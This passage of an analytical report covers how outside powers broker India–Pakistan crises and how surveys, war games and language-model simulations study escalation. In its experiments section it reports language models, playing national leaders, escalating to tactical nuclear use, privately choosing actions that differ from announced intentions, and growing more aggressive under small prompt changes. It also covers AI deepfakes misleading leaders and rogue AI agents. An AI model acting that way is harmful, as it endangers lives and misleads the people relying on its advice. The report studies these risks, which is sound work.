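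By 2008 the United States and China were helping each other. At American prompting, China told Pakistan that it would not block the UN listing of militants whom India accused of killing 174 people in Mumbai. In December, Pakistan's army chief issued a calming statement immediately after meeting the Chinese envoy. Neither the United States nor China had anything to gain from a war between India and Pakistan. Washington needed Pakistan for the war in Afghanistan, and China wanted a quiet border.

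### Brokered bargaining

Moeed Yusuf, Pakistan's national security adviser from 2019 to 2022, calls this kind of crisis "brokered bargaining". Classic theories of nuclear deterrence have two players, each trying to frighten the other into backing down. Yusuf adds a third, a stronger outside power that wants the crisis to end. The regional rivals still threaten each other, but each also tries to alarm the outside power enough that it will restrain the other side. Each must also avoid appearing so reckless that the outside power blames it for the danger.

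The standoff of 2001–02 shows most clearly how India and Pakistan have tried to draw in the United States. After militants attacked the Indian parliament in December 2001, India mobilised for war, and nearly a million soldiers from the two armies faced each other. In *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, a report for the Nautilus Institute, Yusuf and Zeb (2026) describe how the two countries competed for American support. Pakistan reminded Washington that the Indian army was forcing it to focus on its eastern border when the Americans needed it on the Afghan border. India's threats were also aimed partly at Washington, even though India has long rejected outside mediation.

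In June 2002 Richard Armitage, the US deputy secretary of state, obtained Musharraf's pledge to permanently stop militants from crossing the Line of Control. He took it to Delhi and, at India's request, announced it publicly. India could present the pledge as a result of its mobilisation, while Musharraf had made it to the United States rather than to India. By late June, infiltration and firing across the line had fallen by 90%, according to Sood.

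This arrangement stops the chain of catalytic escalation before the third link. An outside power still becomes involved, as at the second link, but it puts pressure on both rivals, so the other great power has no move to counter and may even help. A catalytic posture, by contrast, aims to draw in a patron that would take its client's side.

Messages can still go wrong when they pass through a third party. During the Mumbai crisis, Pakistani president Asif Ali Zardari took a call from a man who claimed to be India's foreign minister and threatened an imminent attack. Pakistan's military prepared for war until Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, confirmed that the call was a hoax. The caller was a jailed member of al-Qaeda. Soon afterwards, Senator John McCain visited the region and gave Pakistan the impression that India might strike and that Washington could not stop it. Pakistan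 replied, through the Americans, that it would retaliate at once. A false flag works much like the hoax call, which failed because Zardari's officials could check with someone both governments trusted.

A simple inequality shows why that trust matters. Suppose a rival would gain E from escalating further. If it stops, there is a chance q that the broker will get it an acceptable way out, which is worth X. If it refuses to stop, the broker sides with its enemy, at a cost of C. Stopping is better if

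q × X + C > E

If X is 10 and E is 12, in arbitrary units, a neutral broker might give both rivals a q of 0.8 and a C of 6. Then qX + C is 14, which is more than E, so both stop. If the broker favours India, Pakistan doubts that it will be treated fairly, so its q falls to 0.4, and it expects hostility whatever it does, so its C falls to 2. Its total is 6, and it fights on. India is confident of a good way out, so its q rises to 0.9, but it doubts that a friend would punish it, so its C falls to 1. Its total is 10, and it fights on as well. With these invented numbers, the broker's bias makes both rivals harder to stop, including the one it favours.

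### Nuclear signals as noise

Yusuf and Zeb examined five crises from 2001 to 2025 and found no public evidence that Pakistan had begun preparing to use nuclear weapons in any of them. Neither India nor Pakistan keeps its arsenal on hair-trigger alert, so each would have to take several steps before it could credibly threaten a launch. Yusuf and Zeb describe most of Pakistan's signals, such as tests of missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, as "noise" meant to warn India and outside powers.

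Some of the signals were meant to reassure. In January 2002 General Khalid Kidwai, who ran Pakistan's nuclear programme, told two visiting Italian physicists that Pakistan would use its nuclear weapons only if India seized a large part of the country, destroyed much of its army or air force, strangled its economy or caused its internal collapse. This was a threat, but the conditions were extreme enough to suggest that a border clash would not lead to a nuclear strike. Yusuf and Zeb also find that provocative nuclear talk declined with each crisis after 1998.

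Yusuf and Zeb's choice of cases helps their argument, because their five crises do not include Kargil. Bruce Riedel, who worked on Clinton's National Security Council, later wrote that American intelligence had detected Pakistani preparations to deploy nuclear weapons during that 1999 conflict. Musharraf denied this, and India denied moving its own weapons. The evidence is therefore unclear, but it concerns the kind of preparation that Yusuf and Zeb rule out for the later crises.

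A nuclear signal meant only for show can also cause real alarm. In February 2019 a suicide bomber killed more than forty Indian paramilitaries at Pulwama in Kashmir, and India bombed what it called a militant training camp at Balakot, in Pakistan proper. The next day Pakistan sent aircraft over the Line of Control, shot down an Indian jet and captured its pilot. It also announced that the committee that controls its nuclear weapons had met. Mike Pompeo, the US secretary of state, later wrote that his officials took several hours to convince each side that the other was not preparing for nuclear war.

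Yusuf and Zeb write that Pakistan's leaders never believed India was about to put nuclear warheads on its missiles. But according to Sood, Pakistan's army chief told John Bolton, the American national security adviser, that India had been the first to deploy its nuclear weapons. The general may have exaggerated to bring Washington in, as the theory of brokered bargaining would predict, or the Americans may have misunderstood a warning about dual-use missiles. Either way, the United States thought the danger was greater than the rivals did, which made it act quickly but could also have led it to act wrongly.

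Sood agrees that many nuclear signals were aimed at outsiders, but he sees them as part of a Pakistani strategy. In his account, Pakistan lets militants attack India, relies on its nuclear weapons to deter a large reprisal, and counts on the United States to restrain India and on China for political support. Yusuf and Zeb describe Pakistan as mostly reacting to Indian threats. Both accounts reflect the writers' backgrounds, and they differ most over Pakistan's responsibility for the militants. They agree that outside powers have repeatedly helped to end crises.

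### How the limits on force loosened

India has used more force in each crisis since 2016. In 1999 it ordered its aircraft not to cross the Line of Control, and in 2001–02 and 2008 it did not attack. In September 2016, after militants killed nineteen soldiers at Uri, Indian special forces raided across the line, and the government publicised the raid. In 2019 the air force struck beyond Kashmir.

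The American response changed at the same time. Washington had opposed any Indian attack in the earlier crises, but in 2016 it hinted that India had a right to strike, although India had not told it about the raid in advance. After the Pulwama bombing, Bolton reportedly supported India's right to self-defence. Pakistan's foreign minister could not reach Pompeo in the days before the Balakot strike, and when contact resumed, the Americans urged Pakistan not to retaliate. Pakistan did so without telling them. The inequality suggests this outcome when one side doubts that the broker will treat it fairly and the other doubts that it will be punished.

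By 2019, the United States wanted India as a partner against China, and it needed Pakistan less as it prepared to leave Afghanistan. Domestic politics also pushed India towards force. Narendra Modi, the prime minister since 2014, had promised to be tougher than his predecessors, and the Pulwama bombing came shortly before a general election. India might have struck in 2019 even if Washington had objected.

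### The war of May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed twenty-six civilians, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, called the attack a false flag and asked for an international investigation. India suspended the 1960 treaty under which the two countries share the waters of the Indus. President Trump was asked on 25 April whether he would help and replied that India and Pakistan would figure it out one way or another.

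In a twenty-five-minute attack early on 7 May, India struck nine sites that it linked to militants, including the headquarters of two groups in Punjab, Pakistan's heartland. India then told the Pakistani military that it had avoided military targets and that the operation was over unless Pakistan escalated. Pakistan claimed that the strikes had killed thirty-one civilians and that its air force had shot down five Indian aircraft. On 8 May J. D. Vance, the American vice-president, said that the United States would not get involved in a war that was "fundamentally none of our business".

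For three nights the two countries attacked each other with missiles, artillery and drones, and then they began hitting each other's air bases. According to Sood, Pakistan attacked twenty-six targets on the night of 9 May, and India struck nine airfields the next morning. Yusuf and Zeb describe Pakistan's main operation as a response to Indian attacks on its bases. Both sides were firing through the night, so each could regard its own attack as a response. One of the bases India struck, at Chaklala, is close to the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons.

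Washington changed its mind within a day of Vance's remark. American officials had received intelligence that they called alarming but did not describe in public, and there were reports that Pakistan would convene its nuclear command committee. Vance called Modi on the evening of 9 May to warn him of a dramatic escalation. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, then called Pakistan's army chief, General Asim Munir, and both foreign ministers. He told each government that the other would stop if it did. According to Yusuf and Zeb, the Pakistani prime minister called off the committee meeting, but his defence minister said only that no meeting had taken place.

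On the afternoon of 10 May the two countries' directors of military operations spoke by telephone, and a ceasefire began at 5 p.m. Trump announced the ceasefire on social media before either government did and credited American mediation. Pakistan thanked him, but India insisted that the two militaries had agreed to it between themselves.

Both versions are partly true. Indian and Pakistani officers agreed the final terms directly, but they did so within a day of the American calls, and Yusuf and Zeb point out that India stopped before it felt it had achieved its aims. They also write that India appears to have sought American support as Pakistan's counterattack began. India has a strong reason to deny this. Since 1972 it has held that the two countries must settle their disputes without outsiders, because it fears that mediation over a ceasefire would lead to mediation over Kashmir. The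 day after the ceasefire, Trump offered to help find a solution there.

Trump's public claims of mediation made it harder for the United States to mediate. In earlier crises American officials usually worked quietly, so each government could tell its voters that it had won. In June, Modi told Trump by telephone that India had never accepted mediation and never would, while Pakistan nominated Trump for the Nobel Peace Prize. In the next crisis, India may be slower to take Washington's calls or to act on them.

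### Chinese weapons and the claim of live intelligence

China supplied about four-fifths of Pakistan's arms imports in the five years before the war, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Pakistan's air force used Chinese-made J-10C fighters and PL-15 missiles, which can hit aircraft far beyond the pilot's sight. Yusuf and Zeb write that a J-10C brought down a Rafale, the first combat loss of India's most advanced French fighter. India's most senior military officer admitted at the end of May that it had lost some aircraft but did not say how many or which types.

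Arms sales are a common form of support, and the United States and France have sold many weapons to India. In July, India made a more serious accusation. Lieutenant General Rahul Singh, the deputy chief of the army staff, said that China had given Pakistan live information about Indian deployments during the fighting. As evidence, he said that Pakistani officers in talks with the Indian military had known that a particular Indian weapon was ready to fire and had asked India to pull it back.

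General Munir called suggestions of outside support irresponsible and factually incorrect. China's foreign ministry said its military cooperation with Pakistan was normal and not aimed at any third country. Neither reply addressed the weapon General Singh had described.

His example shows that Pakistan knew something about India's deployments, but not how it knew. The information could have come from Pakistan's own radars and agents, commercial satellite images or Chinese satellites. Even if it came from Chinese satellites, it matters whether China sent routine images or its officers helped choose targets during the fighting. Sood writes that early assessments indicate a critical Chinese role in supplying real-time information, but he does not identify the assessments. India has an interest in blaming its losses on Chinese help, and Pakistan has an interest in taking all the credit. Some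 Chinese intelligence support is likely, given how closely the Chinese and Pakistani militaries work together, but the claim that it was live and decisive remains unproven.

The United States has faced a similar claim. In 2023 *U.S. News & World Report* reported that American intelligence had given India real-time details of Chinese positions before a border clash in December 2022. The White House would not confirm the report. If both reports are right, each great power has helped its partner fight a neighbour by supplying intelligence that the neighbour could not easily trace.

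In the 2025 crisis, China supported Pakistan, while India was a close partner of the United States. But the United States did not respond to China's help with threats or deployments. US officials were worried about a nuclear war between India and Pakistan and treated Chinese support for Pakistan as secondary. Publicly, China called the Indian strikes regrettable and urged both sides to show restraint. In December, its foreign minister, Wang Yi, listed the crisis among those China had helped mediate, a claim India rejected.

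### The Saudi pact and the next trigger

On 17 September 2025 Saudi Arabia and Pakistan signed a defence agreement in Riyadh. They declared in a joint statement that aggression against either would count as aggression against both. They did not publish the full text of the agreement, so it is unclear what either must do if the other is attacked. Pakistan's defence minister first suggested that his country's nuclear capabilities would be available to the Saudis, then said that nuclear weapons were not under discussion.

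The pact matters because Saudi Arabia was among the countries trying to calm the crisis in May, when Washington was holding back. Riyadh also has close economic ties with India and is unlikely to fight it. But the pact gives India a reason to doubt Saudi neutrality and Pakistan a reason to expect Saudi support. It also ties Pakistan, which buys most of its weapons from China, to Saudi Arabia, which relies on the United States for protection. A war that began in Kashmir could therefore put a formal obligation on Saudi Arabia, and one that began in the Gulf could put a formal obligation on Pakistan.

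Two days after the ceasefire, Modi announced that India had only paused its operation, would treat terrorism as an act of war, and would no longer distinguish between militants and the governments behind them. On 10 November 2025, a car exploded near the Red Fort in Delhi and killed more than a dozen people. The Indian government called it a terrorist attack but did not strike Pakistan. Modi's announcement therefore did not commit India to retaliate automatically, though it will make restraint harder to explain after an attack with a clearer link to Pakistan.

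The next crisis might also start on the Pakistani side. A suicide bomber struck Islamabad the day after the Delhi explosion, and the Pakistani government blamed groups that it said India supported, which India denied. Yusuf and Zeb warn that Pakistan, which has so far absorbed such attacks, may feel compelled to hit back. India would then be asking outsiders to restrain Pakistan.

### Fear of nuclear war against the loss of a neutral broker

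On one reading of this record, fear of nuclear war keeps outside powers working together. The United States and China urged restraint in every crisis from 1990 to 2019, despite their other disputes. In 2025, the US administration wanted to stay out but became deeply involved once it saw a nuclear danger. Neither country has sent forces against the other over South Asia.

The opposing view is that the United States and China are lining up behind opposite sides, which will leave nobody to mediate. American policy has leaned towards India since 2016, and Pakistan's dependence on Chinese weapons has grown. China's border dispute with India, in which at least twenty Indian soldiers died in 2020, already makes it a poor mediator. Yusuf and Zeb ask whether Pakistan will keep relying on Washington if it expects the Americans to side with India. If Pakistan stops, they think both it and India may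 rely more on nuclear threats.

The record best supports the first reading on how crises end, but the second explains more about how far they escalate beforehand. In 2019 and 2025, the United States stood back while India struck and began to press both sides only after Pakistan had retaliated. Fear of nuclear war therefore moved outside powers to act later each time, after more had been destroyed. That delay leaves less time to correct a mistake, and the 2008 hoax call shows how easily mistakes can arise.

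If India and Pakistan both expect Washington to step in before a crisis becomes nuclear, each may be more willing to escalate. Sood concludes that outside intervention has defused crises but has not deterred later ones. Luck may also partly explain why these crises did not become nuclear. Six or seven crises are too few to show that intervention works reliably, particularly as India's use of force has increased and the last two crises were the hardest tests.

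The great powers are less closely aligned with India and Pakistan than the second reading suggests. The United States has no defence treaty with India, and in August 2025 it raised tariffs on most Indian goods to 50%, partly to punish India for buying Russian oil. Trump had received General Munir at the White House two months earlier. China has no treaty obligation to fight for Pakistan either. A broker that has disputes with both rivals may be no more effective than one that favours one of them, but it is less likely to join a war between them.

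The arms race ties the four countries together more closely than their promises do. Das, in *Cascades of Competition*, describes a cascade in which China expands its nuclear forces to keep up with the United States, India responds to China, and Pakistan responds to India. Sood similarly calls the relationships a chain of loosely linked pairs. An American decision about missile defence can therefore change what Pakistan thinks it needs, even if neither government was thinking of the other. The cascade works over years, so it cannot start a confrontation overnight, but it can make the next crisis shorter and more dangerous, for example if India and Pakistan begin to keep weapons ready for use.

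All these crises happened when the United States and China were not close to fighting each other. They would find it much harder to cooperate if India and Pakistan went to war during a standoff over Taiwan. China might then want India to keep its army facing Pakistan, while the United States might want India free to put pressure on China's border. Either could decide that a few more days of fighting in Kashmir suited it, as Kissinger did with the Arab–Israeli war in 1973 when he gave Israel more time to fight.

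China could also become a party to the war without choosing to. For example, an Indian missile aimed at a Pakistani air base might kill Chinese technicians servicing J-10Cs after Indian officials had already accused China of guiding Pakistan's missiles. China would want revenge or at least an apology, and India would claim that the technicians were taking part in the war. If India then asked the United States for intelligence on Chinese troops along India's northern border, and the United States provided it, as it reportedly did in 2022, the American officials who would normally call both sides to arrange a ceasefire would be helping one of them.

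## Experiments and war games on escalation and retaliation

Third parties have drawn two great powers into a crisis only a handful of times, and those crises differ in too many ways for anyone to isolate a cause. Researchers have therefore staged artificial crises, in which they can change one detail and keep the rest the same. They ask members of the public what they would support, run simulations in which language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) play national leaders, and observe the choices officials and experts make in war games. None of these methods measures what a government does in a real crisis, when its leaders have far more to lose.

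### What the public says it would support

In a survey experiment, researchers give randomly chosen groups different versions of the same story and compare their answers. Some of these experiments have tested whether people react to the damage an attack does or to the weapon used. If only the damage matters, people should support the same response to a cyberattack that blacks out a city as to a bombing raid that causes the same blackout.

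In an experiment reported in *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider presented American respondents with cyber, conventional and nuclear attacks that caused comparable damage. Support for retaliating with force was considerably lower after the cyberattack, even among people who judged the damage to be about as bad. If the same holds for data centres, Americans would be more willing to retaliate with force if a missile destroyed the servers than if malware did.

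Schelling argued in the 1960s that the small American garrison in West Berlin could not stop a Soviet attack but could die in a way that would force Washington to fight. Strategists call such a force a tripwire. Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward tested the idea in *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021), because earlier research had found that casualties during a war reduce support for it. They proposed that deaths at the start might instead increase support, because people may want revenge or fear that their country will look weak if it does nothing.

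*How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea are a viable tripwire?* (Hot Air, 2018) reports results from a survey that varied whether American troops were present in the country under attack. Support for intervention was about 3 percentage points higher when tens of thousands of troops were there, and a force of a few thousand had about the same effect. A treaty with the victim added about 5 points, as did approval by the UN Security Council. These effects are small enough that a researcher needs roughly 4,400 respondents per version of the story to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference, so the gap between troops and a treaty means little. The survey measured the effect of having troops in the country, which is a weaker test of the tripwire than measuring the effect of their deaths.

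Neither line of research concerned data centres, so applying the findings to them is a guess. An armed attack that destroys servers and kills nobody, as a strike like Iran's on American data centres in the Gulf in 2026 might, would leave no deaths to avenge. But the fear of looking weak would remain, and the public would still react more strongly to a missile strike than to a cyberattack. I expect support for retaliation to be higher than after a cyberattack with the same effect and lower than after an attack that killed Americans.

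Two American decisions fit that ordering. In June 2019, Iran shot down an unmanned American drone. President Trump approved strikes on Iran but called them off, saying that killing about 150 people would not be proportionate. That December, a rocket killed an American contractor in Iraq. The United States bombed the militia it blamed and, within a week of the rocket attack, killed Qassem Soleimani, Iran's most prominent general. By then a crowd had also attacked the American embassy in Baghdad, so the contractor's death was not the only difference between the two cases.

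### Language models as national leaders

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) introduced a simulation that others have since reused. In each run, one model played all eight countries in an imaginary world for fourteen days. Each day every country chose from 27 actions, scored from −2 for moves such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. The researchers tested five models from three starting points (peace, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times. All five models escalated early, and none became less aggressive over time. The worst was a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to reward the ones they prefer.

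An invasion involving two of the eight countries could draw in the others, which comes close to catalytic escalation. But the score measures how aggressively each country acted, not who drew it in.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 107 national security experts in the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on many choices but differed on particular actions. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, which suggests that the models were poor stand-ins for individual people.

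Developers have since replaced all the models involved, so these results are now mostly of historical interest. They also depended heavily on settings. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran Rivera's peaceful starting point with a small model from the French company Mistral. They varied the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, and added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. They ran each version ten times.

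| Version | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 1.0 | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Prompt to weigh goals against risks | 4.61 | −28% |
| Prompt to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |

With the original prompt, each country took an average of 0.08 nuclear actions per game, or about six in total across the ten games. With the de-escalation prompt, there were none. Elbaum and Panter concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security work are premature. But if a sentence or two can more than halve a model's aggression, a careless or hostile sentence might raise it as easily. Their score also ignores whether a country achieved its aims, so a model that surrendered everything would be rated very highly.

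In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a strategist at King's College London, ran a longer and harsher test with newer models. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers modelled loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

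On every turn, both models first assessed the situation and forecast the rival's next move. Each then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ. They chose at the same time from 30 options on a ladder adapted from Kahn's, which ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne numbered the rungs but showed the models only the verbal descriptions. Rungs at 125 or above meant nuclear threats or displays, those at 450 or above meant the use of tactical nuclear weapons, those at 850 or above meant the threat of a strategic strike, and 1,000 meant all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more violent one and told only that model that the change was an accident.

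The table gives the share of games in which each model reached at least the level named, and its record against the other two.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear threats or displays | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic strike | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Games won without a deadline | 100% | 25% | 0% |
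| Games won with a deadline | 33% | 38% | 75% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games between AI models. Only Gemini chose all-out war, though GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated its lesser choices. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent backed down only 25% of the time. No model picked any of the eight concessions on the escalation ladder. The mildest action any model chose was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of all actions. In 1973, by contrast, Brezhnev did not respond to an American nuclear alert.

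The game's rules explain part of this violence. The side that acts more aggressively gains territory in proportion to the difference in aggression, and a large enough gain wins the game. A player that uses nuclear weapons loses some of its forces, but the game has no dead citizens or ruined cities to weigh against victory. A model that plays to win therefore has a reason to escalate that no president would have. Payne considers another objection, that the Cold War setting led the models to copy Cold War thinking, and answers that the three models behaved very differently under the same prompts. This shows that the setting did not dictate their behaviour, but not how they would behave in a different setting.

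The effect of deadlines is the most useful finding for catalytic escalation. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games and lost every match against the other models. In games with a known final turn, it used them every time. Opposing models that had come to predict restraint from its earlier play did not predict the change. A client that is about to be overrun puts its patron under a similar deadline, as Egypt's trapped army did in 1973. However, Payne wrote the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effect from that of the other scenario details.

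Allies appear in these games only in the scenario text and cannot act. In one scenario, a leader who backed down risked a cascade of defections by allies. When Claude played against Gemini, the crisis escalated to the threat of a strategic strike and ended in 16 turns. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the crisis lasted the full 40 turns without going beyond nuclear threats and displays, although one side slowly lost ground. The same worry about allies produced different results depending on which models were playing. Payne leaves crises with several parties to future work.

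*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) studies pressure inside an alliance by having eight AI models play a game about the sovereignty of Greenland, which belongs to Denmark. A round counted as escalatory if the model chose military posturing, economic pressure, hostile rhetoric or withdrawal from the alliance. All eight models escalated more when the prompt primed them with coercion. Chinese models, including DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi, also behaved systematically differently from American and European ones. If officials in Washington and Beijing each consulted their own country's models during a crisis, they might receive different advice about the same events.

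Nobody can yet explain these tendencies. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game in which AI players ran two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute, and its subtitle gives the answer "We Don't Know." How much this matters in practice depends on what governments use the models for. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, and Payne says nobody proposes it. The danger is more likely to come from models advising people who are short of time.

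It is also unclear whether models are more aggressive than people. Payne reads *Human vs. Machine* as showing that they are. *Artificial Instinct* (2024), from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, found the opposite. In a December 2024 game, a human team and an AI team each acted as the US National Security Council during a crisis over Taiwan. The humans kept escalating and signalling that they would confront China directly, while the AI team played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation. This was a single game, and a different model or prompt might have reversed the result.

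### War games with human players

Human players bring habits and professional beliefs that they could not list in a questionnaire. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that much of a game's value lies in watching how and why players make their decisions. But human players are expensive, so most games are run only a few times.

Some war games have large samples. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a war game in which 580 players faced a crisis involving cyberattacks and nuclear weapons. Fear that hackers had got into their nuclear systems did not make players rush to fire before they lost control of them. The greater danger was that having a way into the enemy's systems made players confident and tempted them to attack its nuclear forces. Some players who knew that their own systems were vulnerable also moved towards automating them or giving subordinates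 launch authority in advance.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research centre in Washington, ran randomised games in early 2023 for players with at least ten years' experience in national security. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that what players knew about a rival great power's use of AI had no observable effect on their strategy. Both studies examine how two rivals treat each other once a crisis has begun, not how a third party might start it.

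The Hoover Institution's game comes closer to an AI confrontation. The brief for players (Hoover Institution, 2023) describes a fictional crisis between the United States and China in 2026. Keating (2026), in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, describes playing a version in autumn 2025 with congressional staff and China specialists. His team acted as the generals advising Xi Jinping. After an American arms sale to Taiwan, both navies crowded the area, and the team had to decide whether to switch on an AI system that could coordinate the defences of every Chinese ship and had been 95% accurate in tests. They switched it on but required a human order before it could fire. The system then malfunctioned, as scripted, and killed American sailors anyway, and Washington moved towards a formal alliance with Taiwan.

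Every group in that game kept a human in control, however bad the crisis became. This is evidence of how such people think they should behave, but it is weak evidence of whether the precaution works, because the organisers had written the accident into the scenario beforehand. Taiwan received weapons and warships but made no decisions of its own.

In July 2026 CSIS ran a war game for members of two House committees, simulating a crisis over Taiwan in 2027. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) and CSIS's own account, *Red Kraken*, describe the exercise. A bipartisan group played the United States. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played China, which aimed to delay the American military.

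Both sides spread a limited supply of tokens over ten targets, five physical, such as ports and railways, and five involving AI, such as logistics software. A side needed a lead of three tokens to win a target. The Americans spread their defences widely, while the agent concentrated on West Coast ports, which it disrupted for three to five days, then turned to the software and data used to plan shipments. The organisers concluded that federal agencies should protect the commercial systems behind military transport and that Congress should test new laws against such agents.

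The result depends a good deal on the rules. For example, if each side had 20 tokens and the Americans put two on each target, an attacker who guessed this could put five on each of four ports or networks and win all four, with or without AI. The American moves that CSIS describes are all defensive, so the exercise shows where lawmakers would place defenses but not whether they would retaliate.

A RAND exercise comes closest to a crisis that a third party starts. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the same two-hour scenario, starting in spring 2025, in which a total of 50 participants played the president's top security advisers. Seven were current or former senior US officials, ten were government staff and the rest were analysts. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people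 in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, investigators had traced the attack to AI agents that no one controlled.

The participants' preferred response depended almost entirely on who was responsible. If China was, they said, it was an act of war, and the United States should move to pre-empt Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were, they would want China in a broad coalition. If rogue AI was, they would need Beijing's help at once to lock down networks. These responses are incompatible, so a government that wrongly blamed China in the first week would have begun confronting a country whose help it needed in the second.

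Participants also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses, so they would have felt the pressure to act early that Schelling warned about. They looked for measures that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as hardening critical infrastructure and isolating compromised data centres. They also wanted to set up a channel to Beijing about rogue AI before any crisis, much as Washington and Moscow agreed in 1971 to consult about unexplained nuclear incidents. The organisers concluded that the United States needs a faster way to attribute AI-enabled attacks.

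Smith and colleagues report what participants favoured under each assumption, but not how many would have acted against China before learning whether it was guilty, which is the number that matters most for catalytic escalation. Every group also learned the truth in the same order, so no comparison group heard that China was guilty.

RAND has run other exercises since. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, put 119 participants through ten sessions about the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, had senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France play cabinet members in an AI-enabled crisis. Neither team set out to study how a third party might turn the United States and China against each other.

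None of these games isolates the third party's role. To do that, an organiser would have to give different teams the same event, say a destroyed American data centre, and vary only whether the attacker was a militia acting alone, a client of China or China itself. Comparing how many teams then moved forces against China would show how much the third party matters. If 30% of teams did so in one version and 60% in another, the organiser would need about 42 teams per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With teams of six, two versions would take roughly 500 players, fewer than Schneider and her colleagues recruited.

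Such a game would also need Chinese players, because the third step in the chain is the rival patron's response. American staff played the Chinese generals in Keating's game, an American-built agent played Beijing in the CSIS exercise, and no one played China in RAND's four sessions.

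## AI deception and autonomous weapons in real crises

Many of the tools a third party might choose have already been used in recent wars. In *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (2021), James Johnson argued that these tools are worrying, and he extended the argument in a 2023 book, *AI and the Bomb*.

### Johnson's argument

Johnson's premise is that AI makes deception easier. In 2019 thieves used voice-mimicking software to deceive the head of a British energy firm, in the first reported theft of its kind. The hoax call that alarmed Pakistan's president in 2008 needed a good impersonator, but software can now do that job. Detection lags behind, and Johnson quotes the computer scientist Hany Farid's estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more people work on manipulating content than on detecting manipulation.

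He then argues that crises leave less time for checking. Officers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command have less than three minutes to assess the first signs of an incoming missile. Neighbours such as India and Pakistan would have even less time before a missile landed.

He also thinks leaders under pressure assume the worst. People tend to fit ambiguous evidence to what they already believe, so if they suspect a rival, a routine troop movement can look like preparation for an attack. Meanwhile, voters may be demanding revenge.

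If all three claims hold, a group with no nuclear weapons could provoke states that have them. Kahn's ambitious nation would have had to risk destruction to do this. Johnson mainly has in mind terrorists and proxies, some of whom would not care about the risk.

In each of his scenarios, a third party plants false evidence during a crisis, and one nuclear state concludes that its rival is about to strike and strikes first. The book opens with a different story, which also appears in Johnson's *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War* (2022). A Taiwanese patrol boat accidentally sinks a Chinese drone vessel, online fakes inflame the dispute, and AI advisory systems in Washington and Beijing each interpret the other side's precautions as preparations for war. Less than two hours later, both countries have used nuclear weapons. Nobody planned this war, so it is catalytic only in the wider sense.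 The reviewer in Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023) thought the book had added a new dimension to the old theory, because any state or group with offensive AI could now affect the nuclear balance.

The argument is weakest where it combines cheap deception with short deadlines. The three-minute deadline applies to missile warnings, which come from satellites and radars. Cheap fakes mostly appear on social media, where a government usually has hours or days to check them. Johnson concedes in a note that an attack on nuclear warning systems would take skills beyond most non-state groups. He expects AI to lower that barrier, but until it does, the groups most willing to provoke a war will mostly be limited to deception that governments have time to check.

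Johnson also writes that authoritarian governments such as China's may want to automate their nuclear forces to keep control in few hands. The June 2026 commentary in AI Frontiers gives evidence against this. Only the chairman of China's Central Military Commission can order a launch, and a study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests by the Chinese army found none about nuclear decisions. The army might keep such a project out of its public tenders, so the study is moderate evidence at best. The commentary agrees with Johnson that AI can mislead decision-makers, and that manoeuvring hypersonic missiles could cut the time they have to decide from 15–30 minutes to under ten.

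The same technology could also expose a plot. Johnson acknowledges in his Modern War Institute essay that software might identify a fake before it does serious damage, or that the accused state might clear itself through a private channel. Kempkey and colleagues, whose claim is more modest than Johnson's, think AI does not create a new route from a regional war to a great-power war, but that it raises the pressure to escalate and weakens the habits that have contained escalation.

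### Why the timing of evidence matters

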